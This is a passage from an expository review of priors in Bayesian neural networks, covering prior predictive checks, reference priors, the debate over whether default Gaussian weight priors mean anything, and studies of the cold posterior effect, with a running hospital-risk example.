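*Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that a blend of this kind, plus a spike at zero, describes the outputs of ReLU networks without biases at any fixed depth and width. The random variance is the product of one random factor per hidden layer, so it fluctuates more as layers are added.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact Marginal Prior Distributions of Finite Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed that the prior over a ReLU network's output at one input is a mixture of the priors of narrower linear networks. For a given patient, each ReLU unit is either off or passes its signal on unchanged, so the active units form a narrower linear network. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives a similar mixture that includes a spike at zero. The spike exists because the output is exactly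 zero whenever every unit in some layer is off, and each unit is off with probability one half. For a layer of fifty units, the chance that all are off is 2⁻⁵⁰, which is negligible. For a network of ten hidden layers with five units each and no biases, the chance that at least one layer is entirely off is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, so about 27% of draws from this prior would put a given patient's risk at exactly 50%.

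Depth also gives a unit's prior heavier tails, as *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves and *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates by simulating a 100-layer network. In layer ℓ, the probability that a unit exceeds a large value r falls roughly like exp(−c · r^(2/ℓ)), where c is a constant. For ℓ = 1 the exponent contains r², as in a normal distribution, so doubling r multiplies it by four. For ℓ = 10, doubling r increases it by only 15%. Most draws from a deep, narrow network therefore give modest outputs, while a few give very large ones. Widening the network counteracts this effect, but the GP limit may still be inaccurate for rare events. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) predicts the tails of wide ReLU networks using large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probabilities of very unlikely outcomes shrink. Its simulations approach the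 predicted rates as the width increases.

*Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* also shows that fixing the scale can make estimates worse. Suppose someone has to estimate p unknown quantities after measuring each one once, with independent normal noise of variance 1. If they report the measurements as their estimates, the expected total squared error is p whatever the true values are, and no method has a smaller worst case. The paper uses the output of a ReLU network with fixed weight variances as the prior for the unknown quantities. For three or more quantities, the resulting Bayesian estimates have a worst case above p. This prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution, but they still fall too quickly, so the estimates pull large true values too far towards zero. Adding a prior on the output variance, which expresses uncertainty about the scale, brings the worst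 case back down to p for five or more quantities. The estimation problem is much simpler than anything a hospital would give a network, as the paper acknowledges, but the result shows that the fixed scale causes the high worst case here, not the network structure.

### A check on an image classifier

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known prior predictive check on a modern network. They wanted to explain why artificially sharpened, or "cold", posteriors gave better predictions. They used a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, and the N(0, 1) prior on every weight that several earlier studies had used. For each draw of the weights, they ran the untrained network on the CIFAR-10 training images, which show ten kinds of object, and averaged the class probabilities over all the images.

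A typical draw from the prior gave nearly every image the same one or few classes. These classes varied from draw to draw, so the average over 100 draws was close to 10% for each class. As in the log-odds example, the balanced average hides extreme individual draws. The prior amounts to believing that almost all photographs show the same kind of thing, while not knowing which kind. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that N(0, 1) is a poor prior from a subjective Bayesian point of view.

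They then tried to fix this by taking the prior's variance from He scaling, a common rule for setting a network's weights at the start of training. The rule sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. Networks drawn from this prior still concentrated on the same classes for all images, even when the biases had a standard deviation of only 0.000001. A much smaller network, which they needed for generating artificial data, also caused trouble. With a standard deviation of 1, it assigned all its inputs to a single class, and with 0.05, the classes were more balanced but hardly depended on the input.

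### Does the architecture make up for a vague prior?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, dispute this reading of the check. Like Neal, they care about the prior on functions rather than the prior on weights, but they argue that the architecture already contains a great deal of knowledge, so a broad Gaussian prior on the weights still produces a sensible prior on functions. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so an object produces much the same response wherever it appears. Wilson's *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that vague weight priors often accurately describe what people believe. People want a particular functional form, which is "by no means vague", but have no strong preference among its weight settings.

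Wilson and Izmailov attribute the result of this check to a prior variance on the wrong scale. The softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, saturates quickly when the outputs are large, so one class gets nearly all the probability. They reproduced the effect with a variance of 10. For a considerable range of smaller variances, single draws from the prior spread probability over the classes, and an analyst can find a good value by testing on held-out data. They also report that, even with a variance of 10, the posterior soon corrected the scale when they trained the network on 10, 100 and 1,000 images.

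The log-odds example supports this point. Under the N(0, 10²) prior, the probability that the risk lies below 1% or above 99% is 65%. It drops to about 2% once the hospital records two patients with the same readings, one who fell ill and one who did not. Very little data can therefore correct a mistake about scale, if the data are relevant to the case in question.

The spread-out draws are weaker evidence than they look. Wilson and Izmailov, like Wenzel and colleagues, averaged the class probabilities over all the images. If that average is concentrated on one class, the network must be assigning nearly every image to that class. An even average could mean either that the network sorts the images into different classes or that it gives every image a 10% probability for every class. The small network with a standard deviation of 0.05 shows that the classes can be balanced even when the outputs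 hardly depend on the input. The failure of He scaling also suggests that choosing a smaller variance isn't always enough, although the two groups scaled their weights differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

Wilson and Izmailov's better evidence comes from correlations between a network's outputs for different images. They drew weights from the prior for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and gave the untrained network handwritten digits. At every prior variance they tried, its outputs were more strongly correlated for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers passed CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network before applying a standard classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%, so random weights in a well-chosen architecture evidently carry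 useful information about photographs.

They consider these correlations far more important than the scale, because the correlations continue to influence the posterior even when the dataset is very large. This supports their case for images, but it is a concern for a fully connected network that reads ten numbers from a patient's record. Such a network has no filters that reflect how blood pressure relates to age. Its prior correlations come from formulas like the one for ρ above, which gives a correlation close to 1 between the outputs for patients at x = 5 and x = 10.

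## What does the network's final probability mean, and whose belief is it?

A hospital's network gives a patient a 16% risk of death. This could be the neutral analyst's figure from the toy example in the first section, with death as the outcome. Setting A gives the patient a 10% risk and setting B gives 40%, the prior is 50/50, and one of eight earlier patients with the same readings died. A relative who hears the 16% might reasonably ask whose belief it is.

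Matsubara and colleagues put the question in general terms. Anyone who reports a probability should be able to say whether it is epistemic or aleatoric, whose belief it quantifies and what it assumes. They call the answers its semantics, and they write that a Bayesian model's final probability largely inherits them from the prior. For a BNN, this leads to the following argument:

1. By Bayes' rule, the final probability depends on the prior.
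2. The final probability therefore expresses somebody's belief only if the prior does.
3. The default weight prior expresses nobody's belief.
4. So the final probability is nobody's considered belief, and a doctor who relies on it cannot say what it means.

The final probability depends on the prior as a matter of ordinary mathematics. Matsubara and colleagues themselves argue that it inherits its meaning from the prior, though they qualify this with "largely" and say only that priors "typically" represent a user's belief. They are more cautious about default priors than this list is, writing only that ad hoc priors "appear to severely limit interpretability". The claim that the default is nobody's belief, and the conclusion about the doctor, are inferences from their reasoning. They mention sensitive uses only as motivation and do not apply the argument to a hospital or a court.

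Nobody disputes that the final probability depends on the prior, although the size of the effect varies with the data. Duersch and Catanach show that this dependence is unavoidable when a network has more weights than there are observations. From any weight setting, there are then directions in which the fit to the data doesn't change, and along them the prior alone determines the posterior. If a hospital trains a network with 600 weights on 200 patients, there are at least 400 such directions. Fifty of them only rescale the ReLU units and never affect a prediction, but the others can change what the network predicts for new patients. Duersch and Catanach think that sensitivity to an arbitrary prior may be unacceptable in high-stakes applications.

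### Four readings of one prior

An analyst could have arrived at the 50/50 prior in several ways. The arithmetic is the same for each, but the meaning of the 16% depends on which one the analyst used.

The analyst may really have thought A and B equally plausible. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood*, call the fullest version of this approach "maximalist": the prior contains everything known before the measurement, and the person who holds it would bet on it. The 16% is then a particular person's belief after seeing eight records, and that person should accept bets at about five to one against the patient's death. Nalisnick (2018), in *On Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, follows the physicist Jaynes in holding that a prior should rest on information that other people could check. For a single unknown risk, a standard family of priors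 works like extra patients added to the record. A doctor whose earlier experience is equivalent to 17 patients, 3 of whom died, would combine it with the hospital's one death in eight and get 4/25, which is again 16%. A colleague can ask where the 17 patients came from, but a prior on a hidden-layer weight has no similar translation into patients.

Alternatively, the analyst may have wanted a prior with as little influence as possible. Statisticians call the formal version a reference prior. It maximises the mutual information between the weights and the data,

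I(w, D) = H(w) − H(w | D)

where H(w) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the prior and H(w | D) is the average uncertainty that remains after the data. In effect, the prior is the one from which the analyst expects to learn the most. With two settings and plentiful data, hardly any uncertainty remains at the end, so the best prior is the one with the most uncertainty at the start, which is 50/50. On this reading the 16% is a benchmark: it is the conclusion that the model and the eight records support when the prior contributes as little as it can. Nobody has to believe it, and Nalisnick describes reference priors as a standard against which to test subjective ones.

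A reference prior need not be flat. Suppose the hospital drops A and B and allows any risk between 0 and 100%, with the same eight patients. A prior that is flat on the risk gives the next patient a 20% chance of dying, while one that is flat on the log-odds gives 12.5%, so what counts as "no opinion" depends on the scale. The Jeffreys prior, which coincides with the reference prior when there is one parameter, gives 16.7% on either scale. Its density on the risk scale rises without limit towards 0 and 100%.

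Nobody can derive a neural network's reference prior by hand, because the formula averages the logarithm of the posterior over every dataset the model could produce. Nalisnick's thesis and Nalisnick and Smyth's *Learning Approximately Objective Priors* (2017) replace the derivation with a search. A computer draws weight settings from a candidate prior, simulates data from them, and adjusts the prior so that data from one setting look improbable under the others. For simple models with known Jeffreys priors, the search recovered those priors better than earlier numerical methods. The neural network in the experiments was a variational autoencoder, which generates data from a few random inputs. The search found a reference prior for those inputs that differed markedly from the usual standard normal.

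That does not provide a reference prior on the weights of a diagnostic network. Nalisnick says that the method's approximation needs checking above about 100 dimensions (the hospital's network has 600), and that reference priors suit such problems poorly because of overfitting. Lee had derived a Jeffreys prior for a network's output weights only, and Nalisnick calls the same derivation for earlier layers intractable. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) continues the search approach using neural networks. Gelman and colleagues doubt the programme for complex models, because its justification assumes data with a strong signal about the parameters of interest. An analyst who uses the standard Gaussian prior cannot call it "objective" in this sense, because nobody has shown that it is a network's reference prior.

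The analyst may instead have chosen the prior from the data. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood p(D), the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. Suppose the only candidates are 50/50 and the pessimist's 20/80. The hospital's eight records are about 1.6 times as probable under 50/50, so the analyst chooses it and reports 16%. That figure is the risk under whichever candidate best predicted the records. If the analyst allows every possible split, the chosen prior puts 100% on A, and the reported risk drops to 10%. This rules out setting B, although a true risk of 40% would produce exactly one death in eight about 9% of the time. With a real network, analysts usually tune only a variance or two, which is less drastic, but the result still depends on the list of candidates.

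Tuning by marginal likelihood can also favor one prior over another when the two give nearly the same predictions. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a parameter that the data determine well. Raising its prior standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 cuts the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 10 but hardly changes the posterior. They conclude that anyone who uses marginal likelihoods must be ready to defend every detail of the prior. That is a problem for an analyst who turned to tuning because the prior was so hard to defend.

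Finally, an engineer may have kept 50/50 because it gave the best predictions on held-out patients. The prior is then a regulariser, which stabilises the fit, and the 16% is the output of a procedure. Whether to trust that figure depends on the procedure's record, specifically whether about 16% of such patients die. Gelman and colleagues therefore count regularisation as a frequentist goal, even within a Bayesian calculation.

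This last reading best fits the history of the standard Gaussian prior. Nalisnick attributes the prior's early adoption mostly to its connection with weight decay. Engineers adopted that penalty because it worked, and it could be rewritten algebraically as a Gaussian prior. Nobody had to believe anything new about the weights to do this, which is good evidence that the default prior doesn't represent anyone's belief.

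### Can a weight prior be judged on its own?

The final probability can inherit a meaning from the prior only if the prior has one, and Gelman and colleagues deny that a prior generally has a meaning by itself. They discuss a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the children of the others, with a standard error of 3.3. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more daughters. But most groups that researchers have compared differ in their share of girls by half a point or less. If the prior reflects this, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, the estimate falls from 8 points to 0.007. With the same sample size, a uniform prior would have been fine for estimating a real difference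 of 5 points or more. So nobody can tell whether a uniform prior is harmless or absurd without knowing which data it will be used with.

Networks are an extreme case of this, because the same N(0, 1) prior on every weight gives quite different predictions in a shallow network and a deep one. Wilson and Izmailov agree, writing in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the prior over parameters "in isolation, has no meaning". Gelman and colleagues recommend checking whether the prior and the model together could generate the kind of data one expects to see. In one of their examples, a logistic regression, the log-odds always have a standard deviation above 3, which pushes the risks towards 0 and 1. They argue that this distribution is not really a prior for ordinary data. The hospital's network with standard normal weights fails this check for the same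 reason, since its log-odds have a standard deviation of about 17.

This view weakens the argument. A doctor who has no opinion about any weight can still look at simulated patients from the untrained network and accept or reject them. If the doctor accepts them, the final probability reflects the doctor's judgement. The inheritance step still holds in a modified form, in which the output expresses a belief only if somebody endorses the prior and the architecture together. The default prior is then nobody's belief because people seldom run this check and endorse the result, not because weights are unintelligible.

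Gelman and colleagues would also drop the question of whose belief the probability is. They are unconvinced by the distinction between subjective and objective priors and prefer to describe a prior by the information it includes. This approach is more useful to scientists who can read each other's models than to the relative in the hospital, who wants to know whether anyone will take responsibility for the probability.

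Wilson argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that vague weight priors often do describe people's beliefs, which contradicts the premise about the default prior. But a prior of 600 independent N(0, 1) weights implies a very firm belief about their overall size. The square root of the sum of their squares lies between about 23.1 and 25.9 with 95% probability, because in high dimensions nearly all of this distribution sits in a thin shell around zero. Someone with no strong preference among weight settings would not bet nineteen to one on that range. Gelman and colleagues point to the same effect in linear regression and say that, if it doesn't match what the analyst knows, the supposed prior is "just a probability measure in the wrong place at the wrong time". Wilson could fairly reply that only the resulting functions matter, but then his defence depends on the prior over functions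 being good.

### The Gelada–Buckman dispute

Carles Gelada started a public quarrel over whether this prior over functions is good when he asserted on Twitter that BNNs make no sense. Wilson replied, and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* collects his reply. About a month after the tweet, Gelada and Buckman set out the criticism at length in a blog post. They accept the Bayesian approach to uncertainty in general, but they argue that a BNN's uncertainty estimates are only as good as its prior over functions, and that nobody has shown this prior to be good.

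Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, none with this patient's combination of readings. Two functions fit all 10,000 equally well, but for this patient one gives a 10% risk and the other 40%. Because their likelihoods are equal, the data do not change the prior odds between them. If the prior favours the lower-risk function by four to one, the network's predicted risk is 16%. If the prior favours neither, it is 25%. Another 10,000 records of the same kind would not change either figure. Gelada and Buckman call a prior "generalization-agnostic" if it gives similar probability to functions that predict new cases well and to functions that merely fit the old ones. They argue that with such a prior, no amount of data reduces the uncertainty about a case outside the dataset.

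Misleading functions of this kind do exist, since earlier experiments showed that networks can fit randomly labelled images perfectly. Gelada and Buckman suspect that Gaussian weight priors fail to penalise them, because a Gaussian gives similar density to neighbouring weight settings and training usually moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or wrong. They say this is speculation. They also concede that BNNs do predict new cases in practice, and suggest that crude approximate inference might be the reason, in which case the Bayesian part contributes little.

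Wilson and Izmailov responded with an experiment in which they replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and estimated the marginal likelihood each time. It fell steadily as the share of random labels rose, both for a Gaussian process and for a 20-layer network with a Gaussian prior. This matters to the dispute because the probability a model gives to new labels after seeing data D is p(D and the new labels) / p(D). A prior that gives correctly labelled photographs a higher marginal likelihood will therefore, on balance, favour correct labels over random ones in its predictions. The same Gaussian process fitted randomly labelled images perfectly, yet it still classified 54.3% of test images correctly when trained on the true labels. A model can therefore be able to fit random labels and still give them low probability.

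This is good evidence against the suspicion that the usual priors are agnostic, at least for photographs, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities are right. In the hospital example, prior odds of four to one give a risk of 16%, while odds of forty to one give about 11%. Both priors assign more probability to the same function, so an experiment that only ranks datasets cannot distinguish between them. The estimate for the 20-layer network also relies on the Laplace approximation, which describes the posterior around a single peak.

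Despite the tone of the exchange, Wilson agrees with Gelada and Buckman that the prior over functions is the one that matters, but they disagree about who has to prove what. Wilson asks what the alternative is, since ordinary training relies on a single weight setting. Gelada and Buckman say that anyone who promises good uncertainty estimates must show that the prior is good, and that until then it is just another hyperparameter, a setting that engineers adjust. An engineer choosing between two methods can reasonably accept Wilson's argument. But when a doctor is deciding whether to operate, Gelada and Buckman's standard seems more appropriate, because a method can beat ordinary training and still give a risk estimate that is too inaccurate to act on.

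### The two kinds of uncertainty

A hospital would not avoid these problems by reporting the epistemic and aleatoric parts separately, because the epistemic figure does not show which data would reduce it. For the patient with eight matching records, the total variance is about 0.13, of which about 0.12 is aleatoric and 0.014 epistemic. The split is almost identical for the patient with no matching records and prior odds of four to one. The first patient's epistemic variance is what remains after eight matching records, and eight more would reduce it. The second patient's comes entirely from the prior, and thousands more records like the existing ones would not reduce it.

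How the analyst arrived at the prior matters here too. If the 50/50 prior is a sincere belief, 0.014 measures one person's remaining doubt. If the prior is a regulariser, 0.014 measures the spread among the settings that the penalty still allows, and an engineer can change it by adjusting the penalty. If the analyst tunes the prior over all possible splits, this figure is exactly zero because the tuning eliminates B, and the report would imply that no further data could help.

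The aleatoric part also depends on the prior, because it is an average over the posterior, although it is supposed to describe chance in the patients themselves. In the first section, the pessimistic analyst got a higher aleatoric figure than the neutral analyst from the same eight records, even though the patient's illness is equally random whoever analyzes it.

### Opaque, wrong, or nobody's

Critics of BNN priors often fail to distinguish between three complaints: that users cannot work out what the prior implies, that the prior is wrong and so makes predictions worse, and that no person holds or endorses it. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* combines the last two when it calls it unclear whether Gaussian priors reflect "our true beliefs" or give the best performance. The paper measures the weights of conventionally trained networks and builds priors that resemble them, which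 improves accuracy on several image datasets. This helps with the complaint about predictions, but the improved prior is a summary of trained networks and is no closer to being anyone's belief.

A prior can be hard to interpret, inaccurate, or nobody's belief, and it can have one of these problems without the others. The uniform prior in the study of beautiful parents is clear but badly wrong. A reference prior for a single risk is clear and often works well, but it is designed not to represent anyone's belief. A doctor's confident opinion is somebody's belief but may be mistaken. A network's default prior may be hard to interpret and still give accurate risks.

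Matsubara and colleagues mainly object to the prior's opacity, although they also cite reports of poor performance. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also raises opacity, listing the interpretability of the final distributions among the barriers to adopting BNNs. Gelada and Buckman care about whether the prior is right, and would presumably accept an opaque prior if someone had shown it to be good.

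Each complaint about the prior needs its own remedy. If the prior is hard to understand, simulating patients from the untrained network can make it clearer. Comparing predicted risks with actual deaths can show that a prior leads to wrong answers. If the prior represents nobody's belief, a senior cardiologist could study the simulated patients and publicly endorse it. The relative would then have someone to ask, but the endorsement would not make the 16% more accurate.

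## How much does the choice of prior change predictions on familiar data?

The easiest complaint about default priors to test is that they make predictions worse. Researchers train the same network under several priors and compare its predictions on new cases from the same source as the training data. If the predictions barely change, the difficulty of interpreting the prior matters less, at least for accuracy. Most experiments of this kind began as attempts to explain an odd finding about temperature.

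### Temperature and the cold posterior effect

The temperature T is a number that sharpens or flattens a posterior. The analyst raises the posterior to the power 1/T and rescales it so that it adds up to one:

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(w | D)^(1/T) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1, this is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. Setting T below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weight settings. As T approaches 0, only the MAP setting remains.

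In the toy example with settings A and B, the neutral analyst's odds after eight patients are about four to one for A. Cooling to T = 1/2 squares the odds to sixteen to one, and the predicted risk falls from 16% to 12%. Sixteen patients with the same record would also have given 12%, because cooling to T = 1/2 counts every patient twice. But it also counts the prior twice, which matters for the pessimistic analyst. That analyst has roughly even odds after eight patients, and squaring even odds leaves them even. The predicted risk stays at 25%, whereas eight more real patients would have lowered it to 16%.

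Some researchers cool only the likelihood, which they call tempering. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T only multiplies its variance by T, so with such a prior, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered posterior with a narrower prior, as Aitchison (2020) explains in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*.

The cold posterior effect is the finding that many BNNs predict held-out data better at some temperature T below 1 than at T = 1. This is puzzling because an analyst with the right model should gain nothing by counting the data twice. If the data arose from weights drawn from the prior, T = 1 would give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues checked this by generating artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, and found that T = 1 predicted best. When a lower temperature gives better predictions on real data,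 something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximate inference.

### Suspicion falls on the prior

Wenzel and colleagues showed the effect in 2020 with a ResNet-20 image classifier, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and a text classifier, trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to label them as positive or negative. At T = 1, both predicted worse than the same networks after ordinary training. The image classifier improved markedly below T = 0.1, and it still beat the ordinary network at T = 0.0001, where each image counts ten thousand times. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier teams had already used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published BNN that worked well at T = 1.

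They then looked for the cause by elimination. Their sampler passed its accuracy checks, and the size of the data batches made little difference. The likelihood seemed an unlikely cause because ordinary training uses the same one successfully. That left the prior, which had also failed their prior predictive check. But the effect persisted at every prior variance they tried, and it grew as they made the networks deeper or wider. They concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

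If the prior is at fault, a better one should reduce the need for cooling. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, which Wenzel and Aitchison co-wrote, tests this. The team first trained networks in the ordinary way, without weight decay, and examined the resulting weights. In a fully connected network with 100 units per layer, the weights were heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values were more common than in a normal distribution. In image networks, weights at neighbouring positions in the same filter were strongly correlated. The team based two kinds of prior on these observations: heavy-tailed priors (Laplace and Student-t) and a correlated Gaussian prior. In the correlated prior, two weights in a filter that are d pixels apart have a correlation of exp(−d), so immediate neighbours have a correlation of 0.37.

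The heavy-tailed priors gave clearly lower error than the Gaussian prior at T = 1 in the fully connected networks, which classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). With these priors, the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed. They made calibration worse on the digits but better on the clothing.

In convolutional networks, the priors gave very similar results at T = 1, but the Gaussian priors did better than the heavy-tailed ones at lower temperatures. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior improved accuracy mostly at low temperatures, so it slightly increased the cold posterior effect. The paper concludes that a wrong prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, and that the best prior almost certainly depends on the architecture and the task. The hospital's network is fully connected, so the first conclusion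 is the relevant one, although digits are a poor stand-in for patients' records.

### Sampling the posterior as accurately as possible

Izmailov and colleagues questioned whether colder posteriors predict better than those at T = 1. In 2021 they used their very compute-intensive Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs to examine posteriors at T = 1, with Gaussian priors and no data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or shifted ones). On CIFAR-10 the sampled network labelled 89.6% of test images correctly, against 83.4% for a single ordinary network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. On IMDB they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy. Colder posteriors were only slightly better calibrated.

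To find out why their results differed from the earlier ones, they ran the code that Wenzel and colleagues had published, with and without augmentation. With augmentation, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6%. Without it, the same cooling reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 80.8%. A version of the network with different normalisation showed the same pattern. They concluded that the benefit of cooling was largely an artefact of augmentation. They suggested that a network trained on many variants of an image has seen more data than the likelihood counts, so counting each image more than once may be reasonable.

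They also compared three prior families on IMDB, drawing 80 samples for each:

| Prior on the weights | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The gap between the best and worst accuracy is 0.6 percentage points, or 150 reviews on a test set of 25,000, the size Wenzel and colleagues used. The scale of the Gaussian prior did not matter much either. Very small variances gave worse results, but a wide range worked well on both datasets, and every variance tested beat ordinary training.

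This is surprising, because the prior still strongly influenced the weights. For most weights in both networks, the posterior standard deviation was close to the prior's. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours networks that make very confident predictions, and that a powerful network can fit the training data while remaining confident. Beyond a certain point, widening the prior further hardly changes the predictions, because the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. Averaging can still produce a moderate probability. If seven of ten sampled weight settings give a patient a 99% risk and three give 1%, the average is about 70%. For some CIFAR-10 test images, their samples did switch between near-certainty that the correct label was right and near-certainty that it was wrong. On this account, the average is sensible only if the data produce the right mix of confident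 networks.

They read the results as evidence that the architecture matters much more than the distribution of the weights. That is a fair reading for accuracy on large image and text datasets. But all the figures in the table are averages over the test set, and two networks with nearly the same average can disagree about individual cases. In the same paper's comparison of inference methods on CIFAR-10, the ensemble of 50 networks was only about one percentage point less accurate than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, yet the two chose different labels for 8.5% of the images. Some of this is sampling noise, since separate runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo disagreed with each other on 6%. The comparison of prior families includes no such count, so we don't know how many individual predictions changed with the prior, which would matter more to a patient than the average.

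### Augmentation and curated labels

The improper counting of augmented images does not fully explain the need for cooling. In 2022 Nabarro and colleagues constructed a valid likelihood for augmented data, which corrects the counting, but cooling was still needed, as Pitas and Arbel (2023) report in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*.

Aitchison had already proposed another fault in the likelihood, namely that it ignores how people select the images. The student labellers of CIFAR-10 had instructions to leave out doubtful pictures, and one of the dataset's creators then checked every label. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if S people independently give it the same label, and the network gives each of them a probability p of choosing "cat". The probability that all of them choose it is

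p × p × … × p = p^S

The usual likelihood includes only one factor of p. With three labellers and p = 0.9, the correct value is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, not 0.9. Raising the likelihood to the power S, the number of labellers, is the same as tempering with a temperature of 1/S. On this account, a temperature below 1 partly corrects an error in the likelihood and is little evidence about the prior.

The theory predicts that the effect will shrink when the training data include every labeller's answer. Aitchison tested this on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Training with one label per image produced a strong cold posterior effect, and training with all the labels removed nearly all of it. The effect also vanished, and eventually reversed, as Aitchison added random errors to the labels. On photographs of galaxies, cooling cut the error to about a third on the images that labellers agreed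 on most, but changed it by only about 20% on images chosen at random. Some effect remained in the random sample, which the theory does not explain.

These results may not carry over from curated data to a hospital that predicts deaths, because the hospital has one outcome per patient and keeps the ambiguous cases. Counting each patient ten times because that worked on CIFAR-10 would have no justification there, and would make the network more certain than the records support.

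Pitas and Arbel doubt that a faulty prior or likelihood fully explains why Bayesian neural networks need a temperature. They used the Laplace approximation on four image datasets without augmentation, and chose the prior's variance by marginal likelihood. The coldest posterior, which is in effect the ordinary trained network, almost always had the best accuracy. A warmer temperature could improve calibration, but it usually reduced accuracy somewhat. They also fitted the approximation around each of ten separately trained networks. At a fixed temperature, accuracy varied between networks even though the prior, likelihood and data were the same. They conclude that a temperature does more than repair the model, and they attribute the need for one to a mismatch of aims, because Bayes' rule updates beliefs without guaranteeing anything about the error rate on new cases. Their experiments cover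 only the Laplace approximation, and they acknowledge that the error bounds in their theoretical argument are often loose.

### When the approximation causes the effect

Another explanation, in which the prior and the likelihood are both correct, appeared in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies the common form of variational inference that gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. It proves that for linear regression this method overstates uncertainty, on average, for new cases that resemble the training data. Most researchers had believed that the method understates uncertainty.

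For example, suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are a patient's blood pressure in the left and right arm, measured relative to the average. Both weights have an N(0, 1) prior, and the noise has variance 1. Suppose the hospital has nine patients, all with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Their outcomes provide a good deal of information about the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but none about the difference. In the exact posterior, if one weight is higher, the other is probably lower, and the variance of the sum is 2/19, or 0.105. The approximation treats the weights as independent and gives each a variance of 1/10, so the variance of the sum is 0.2. For a new patient with equal readings, this is almost twice the correct variance. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the correct variance is 2, but the approximation still gives 0.2.

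Cooling this approximation to temperature T multiplies its variances by T and leaves its average prediction unchanged. A temperature of 0.53 would therefore give exactly the right uncertainty for patients with equal readings. An analyst who tunes T on such patients would see a cold posterior effect and might blame the prior, which is correct by construction. The error can be much larger with more weights. In one experiment, Odgers and colleagues used 1,024 weights, again with all the training data along a single line. For cases on that line, the approximate uncertainty was almost as large as it was before any data were used.

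The proof covers only linear regression. For neural networks, Odgers and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence. They trained two networks on the same simple curve, and the one with 512 units per layer produced much wider intervals than the one with 16. The argument also does not explain the original finding, because Wenzel and colleagues used sampling instead of variational inference. But it shows that an analyst cannot infer a bad prior from the need for a low temperature without first ruling out the approximation as the cause.

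### Four prior families and seven inference methods

Researchers who use BNNs rarely have the computing power for accurate sampling, so they also need to know how the prior affects predictions under methods that need less computation. Cheng and colleagues tested this by combining four prior families (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and the very heavy-tailed Cauchy) with seven inference methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, trained each combination three times, and did not use data augmentation. The seven methods were two forms of variational inference, a Laplace approximation, and four particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart so that they do not all find the same solution.

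For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves of the four priors largely overlapped at all temperatures. The priors differed somewhat on measures of probability quality, for example with one particle method on FashionMNIST, but the inference methods differed much more. The two variational methods performed worst even at their best temperatures, and both showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training and depended less on temperature. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then choose among simple priors.

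This seems to conflict with the success of heavy-tailed priors in fully connected networks, but differences in architecture and inference method between the two studies could explain it. Cheng and colleagues used only convolutional networks and a ResNet, and *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* also found little difference between priors in convolutional networks at T = 1. That earlier study relied on sampling, but it also found little sensitivity to the prior in a supplementary experiment with variational inference. Approximating the posterior with independent normal distributions discards much of what distinguishes a Cauchy prior from a Gaussian one, so the prior may seem unimportant partly because the approximations are too crude to reflect it.

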